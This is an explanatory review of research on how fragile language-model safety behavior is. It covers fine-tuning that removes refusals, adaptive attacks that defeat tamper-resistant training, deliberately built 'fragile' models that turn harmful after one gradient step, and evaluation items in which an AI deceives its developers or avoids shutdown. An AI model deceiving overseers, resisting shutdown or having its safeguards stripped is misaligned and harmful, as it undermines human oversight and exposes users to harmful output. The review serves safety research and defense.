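Training a model to reason can also weaken its refusals. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) argues that this training masks safety behavior without removing it. Placing a sample refusal in the prompt lowered the harmful-response rates of two models derived from DeepSeek-R1 from 29% to 1% on one test. On another, the rates fell from 33% to 17% and from 45% to 23%. Accuracy in mathematics also fell by 11 percentage points in both models. Switching off neurons that matter for reasoning also made the models safer, while switching off random neurons did not.

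However, Li, Si and colleagues note that these models did not start from safety-tuned assistants. The ability to refuse that the prompts brought out must have come from pretraining or from the reasoning data, so the experiment shows that the models had this hidden ability but not that earlier safety tuning survived.

A model can become less safe without any change to its weights, in which case nothing has been erased from it. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four sizes of Qwen3, which can answer with or without written reasoning. Turning the reasoning on raised the rate of unsafe answers at every size, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, though the rise of 1.7 points at the largest size could be due to chance.

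The same paper, from November 2026, describes an attempt to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model derived from Qwen2.5-3B. The method makes many slightly altered copies of the model, scores their responses and moves the weights toward the better copies, while pulling them back toward their starting values. The training set had only 30 prompts, half of them harmless. The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, close to Qwen2.5-3B's 10.5%. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem. Without the pull toward the starting weights, the unsafe share fell only to 13.8%, a drop that could be due to chance.

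As in the one-example experiment, the model ended near the level of its predecessor, but the figure of 30 prompts understates the training involved. The method generated 90,000 responses, and another language model graded each one, so much of the information came from the grades. The result also comes from one model and one training run, and the same grader scored both the training and the test. Latif and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal with a dedicated test either, though they rewarded helpful answers to the harmless prompts. Their experiment is better evidence that developers can repair a reasoning model's safety behavior with little loss of mathematical ability than that the old safety behavior remained in the model.

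## Whether safety behavior can be made harder to displace

Some of what a model has learned about harm may remain after it stops refusing, but anyone who can train a published model can still make it comply. Whether developers can prevent this depends on why safety behavior is so easy to displace. The weakness could be specific to safety, or it could affect any behavior that a model learns late and from little data. It could also come from how developers currently train refusals, in which case the thin-layer reading describes a current practice that better training could change rather than a fixed limit.

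### Why a model might spring back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that late training is fragile in general. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A token that the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so text that the model predicts better takes fewer bits.

Suppose a model has to compress 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 59 million tokens of alignment data, and a little new data then disturbs the fit. Losing one bit per token on the alignment data costs 59 million bits. The same loss on the pretraining text costs 100,000 times as much, so the cheapest place to lose accuracy is the smaller dataset. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this:

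$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

Here $D_1$ is the pretraining data, $D_2$ the alignment data and $D_3$ the new data. The term $\gamma_i$ measures how badly the model compresses dataset $i$, and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The result holds when $k$ is very large and $l$ is very small. In the example, $k$ is 100,000, so the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 100,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, in which the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

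The proof depends on strong assumptions. It treats the datasets as independent and assumes their response probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the main theoretical limitation. It also describes a model fitted to all three datasets at once, with each weighted by its size. Real training uses them one after another, and the latest data has far more influence than its size suggests. If size alone determined influence, the alignment data would barely have changed the model.

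In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved a version after each third of the data. They then trained later versions on the responses of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the responses of later ones. The first direction gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which they take as a sign that models resist moving away from their pretrained state. The loss may also have been lower because the earlier versions wrote simpler text, which is easier to predict.

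In another experiment, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on a larger number of safe responses started out safer, but they lost that safety faster and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. The decline slowed after the initial drop. Safety fell faster at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining. If this pattern holds generally, safety will become easier to displace as models grow.

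However, a return to the pretrained state can't be the whole explanation. In the few-tokens experiments described earlier, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples left the Llama 2 assistant with a higher harmful-response rate than its base model. If the assistant had only reverted, its rate should have stopped near the base model's, so the harmful examples also taught it to comply.

### Whether other habits fade as easily

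The theorem refers only to the sizes of the datasets, not their contents. It therefore predicts that a polite tone, a preferred format or bad behavior would fade as easily as refusals if the model had learned it from equally little data.

Ji and colleagues found some support for this outside safety. They trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, then fine-tuned them on negative reviews, and saw the same rapid drop as with safety. The pattern also appeared when they trained on negative reviews first. In the experiment with saved versions, the average advantage of going backward was 0.039 for general instructions, 0.025 for truthful answers and only 0.014 for safety data. Losses on different datasets aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign in these figures that safety is unusually easy to undo.

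Harmful fine-tuning can be just as easy to displace. As described earlier, about a hundred good examples reversed most of the emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and a single example restored lost refusals.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues found that models learn a stock refusal about as fast as an unrelated fixed sentence. They also measured how strongly training on each kind of response would change a model's weights, by computing the gradient at the output layer of Llama 3 8B for the same four harmful requests. The gradient's size was 58.6 for a stock refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string and 7.3 for safe responses written for each request. By this measure, the stock refusal was about as unnatural for the model as the arbitrary string. This suggests that the weakness lies partly in how developers write refusals, though the responses also differed in length.

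None of these experiments compares safety behavior with another behavior that was trained as much and attacked as directly. The evidence so far suggests that safety behavior is fragile more because it is trained late and on little data than because it concerns safety, but how much its fragility differs from that of other behaviors is unknown.

### Refusals that last longer

If stock refusals are part of the reason safety behavior is easily displaced, training on more specific responses should make it last longer. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B by training one version on stock refusals and another on safe responses that explain what is wrong with the particular request. They then trained both on 7,473 school mathematics problems. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 60.6% to 16.2% in the first version and from 67.7% to 34.2% in the second. Before the mathematics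 training, the two versions had refused harmless XSTest requests about equally often (9.2% and 9.6%), so the second version's advantage didn't come from refusing more requests in general.

The improvement was modest. After further training on 10,000 ordinary instructions, the harmful-response rate was 79.8% with stock refusals and 60.6% with explanations. When the researchers applied the same idea to Mistral 7B using pairs of preferred and rejected responses, the rates after further training were 75.4% and 71.3%. Both versions had started below 1%, so a near-perfect score before fine-tuning was a poor guide to how long the safety would last.

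They also found that a larger share of safety examples in the original training helped a model stay safe through later harmless training, but made it somewhat less useful. Ji and colleagues found that more safety training led to a worse final result, but their second round of training used unsafe responses. More safety data may therefore protect against accidental loss of safety behavior but not deliberate removal.

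Developers can also add safety examples to the later fine-tuning data, as in the 2023 experiments that mixed refusals into harmful and harmless data. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) asked which examples to add. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus a small selection from the safety data of Bianchi and colleagues. The best selections generally contained only refusals of harmful requests and covered many categories of harm. The table gives harmfulness scores, from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful), for one such selection and a random one. With no safety examples, the score was 2.37.

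| Safety examples added | Random selection | Refusals from all categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Choosing carefully helped most at around 150 examples and made little difference by 1,000. On a separate test with adversarial requests, 150 chosen examples gave a harmful-response rate of 20.4%, compared with 27.4% for random ones. Pham and colleagues also found that adding too many safety examples caused over-refusal. (Their headline result, a 41% reduction in harmfulness, matches 100 added examples, or 0.5% of the data, although the abstract gives 0.05%.)

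Choosing examples carefully helped, as it did with STAR-1, which is mild evidence against a single general distinction between harmful and harmless. The experiment is weaker evidence about preserving safety, because "Llama 2 7B" is the name of the base model. If Pham and colleagues used that version, they were instilling refusals rather than protecting existing ones. Either way, mixing in safety examples helps only when the person fine-tuning the model wants it to be safe.

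### Removing knowledge instead of willingness

A developer who publishes a model's weights can still control what the model learns before release, though not what others train it on later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biology that could contribute to biological weapons, then pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the remaining data. They filtered the documents with a list of keywords and, in some versions, a second check by a trained classifier. The strictest version removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

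The filtered models scored low on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge and about as well as the unfiltered model on general abilities. They also substantially resisted relearning the removed knowledge when O'Brien and colleagues trained them on up to 300 million tokens about those topics, in as many as 10,000 gradient steps. Three hundred million tokens is about 400 times as much text as LIMA's 1,000 examples contain. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining.

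These numbers can't be compared directly with the five or ten steps that remove refusals. Refusal is a disposition, since the model could help but declines, whereas filtering removes an ability, so a filtered model might try to answer a dangerous question and get it wrong. Teaching a body of technical knowledge takes a lot of text, but a few examples can make a model use knowledge it already has, as the selection reading predicts.

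Filtering can work for harms that depend on specialized knowledge, but it is less useful against threatening messages or fraudulent emails, which require little beyond ordinary writing ability. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard helped with this, but no defense they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with dangerous information in the prompt.

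### Good examples in pretraining

Developers can also influence a model's dispositions during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) cite work from 2023 and 2025 that built human preferences into pretraining. They tested a related idea, whether models learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI. To do this, they pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behave well or badly in high-stakes situations.

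The researchers measured the effect with 4,174 questions that describe a situation and offer an AI two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding a shutdown. On questions whose scenarios also appeared in the synthetic documents, the ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, while the model trained with documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. On questions with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model hadn't simply memorized answers. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data had a smaller effect, lowering the rates from 45% to 31% and from 40% to 22%.

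Part of the difference remained after later training. Tice and colleagues trained all the models as assistants on the same 2.15 million conversations and then on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen good examples in pretraining. The added documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points.

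The timing of the documents mattered less than one might expect from the elasticity argument. Tice and colleagues trained one model on documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of base-model training, using about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as for a model that saw such documents throughout. After assistant training, the late-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the other. Late training on relatively little data can therefore have a lasting effect, as the documents about an assistant's values did in *Model Spec Midtraining*. However, the late training still used 500 million tokens, far more than any safety dataset with a few hundred examples.

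To see whether the models would drift back toward their pretrained behavior, Tice and colleagues trained them further on about 1.86 million harmless conversations of multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. The rates stayed close to their levels after assistant training, contrary to what the elasticity argument predicts. But they also stayed steady in models trained without the added documents. The experiment shows that harmless training doesn't always erode alignment, but it gives little evidence that the documents made alignment more durable.

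In a harsher test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. All of them became broadly misaligned, including the one with the best pretraining, and no type of pretraining consistently reduced the damage. The two-choice questions measure how a model expects an AI to act, so they are only indirect evidence of whether it would refuse harmful requests.

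### Training against tampering

Some researchers have tried to build resistance to fine-tuning into a model. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates harmful fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights so that the model remains safe after the simulated attack. If this worked in general, safety tuning could remain a small change to the model and still be hard to remove.

The main criticism is that a model may resist only attacks similar to the simulated ones. A real attacker can change the data, learning rate or number of steps until the attack works. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a later evaluation of several such defenses, attacks adapted to them got past them. O'Brien and colleagues report that safeguards meant to resist tampering consistently fail within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. They left one well-known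 method out of their experiments because in earlier tests it resisted fine-tuning poorly, produced garbled text and damaged unrelated abilities. Garbled text can mislead an evaluation, because a model that can no longer write coherently may seem to have kept its safeguards.

*TamperBench* supports the criticism. It searched for the most damaging attack settings, and these overcame even the models that researchers had hardened against tampering. Testing with only one fixed attack could have made some of these models look durable.

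Training a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer likewise protected it much better against harmless fine-tuning than against harmful examples. Better methods can thus make safety behavior harder to lose by accident, so its thinness is partly a result of current training practice. No method described here reliably preserves refusals when someone with the weights tries to remove them. Better training may never overcome this, at least for harms that a model can already carry out.

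### Models that behave alike and change differently

Durability is hard to judge partly because two models can give the same answers and still respond very differently to training. An invented model with two weights, $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$, illustrates this. The version with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and the version with $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$ give the same output for every input, because both pairs of weights multiply to 1.

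We can train both versions for one step on a single example with $x = 1$ and a target of 2, using the squared-error loss $\frac{1}{2}(f(x) - 2)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.01. The gradient for each weight depends on the value of the other. In the first version, both weights become 1.01 and the output rises to 1.02. In the second, $w_1$ becomes 10.001, $w_2$ becomes 0.2 and the output rises to about 2.00. Testing the outputs before training could not have revealed this difference, because both versions gave the same outputs.

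Bakman and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of networks, a second network can exist that gives identical outputs for every input but produces a chosen forbidden output after one gradient step on a given dataset, even a harmless one. The number of forbidden outputs a network can hide this way grows with the number of its internal units. Even unlimited testing of a model's outputs therefore can't guarantee that it will stay safe after an update.

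They also built language models with this weakness on purpose. The table shows harmful-response rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, before and after a single gradient step on harmless data (general instructions from Alpaca or Dolly, or school mathematics).

| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.5% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
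| Fragile version | 4.6% | 91.5% | 77.7% | 7.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.8% | 19.1% | 21.2% | 21.4% |
| Fragile version | 5.2% | 95.6% | 92.0% | 14.7% |

Before the update, the fragile version of Mistral looked safer than the original. Bakman and colleagues write in a short summary of the work that the failure persists over hundreds of further updates.

These models show that extreme fragility is possible, but not that it is typical. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces it, and the two original models changed little after one step. Only the mathematical construction guarantees identical behavior; the fragile language models did not produce exactly the same outputs as the originals, so a sufficiently thorough test might have told them apart.

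Even so, a low harmful-response rate doesn't show how durable the safety behavior is. To measure that, researchers have to train copies of the model and test them afterward, and the choice of training data can determine the result. One step on mathematics left the fragile Llama model nearly unchanged, while one step on general instructions made it answer most harmful requests. A useful durability test therefore has to vary the data, learning rate and number of steps, and report the worst result along with the average. It should also check that the model can still write coherently. Such a test can still miss an update that nobody tried, so Bakman and colleagues recommend examining the weights as well.
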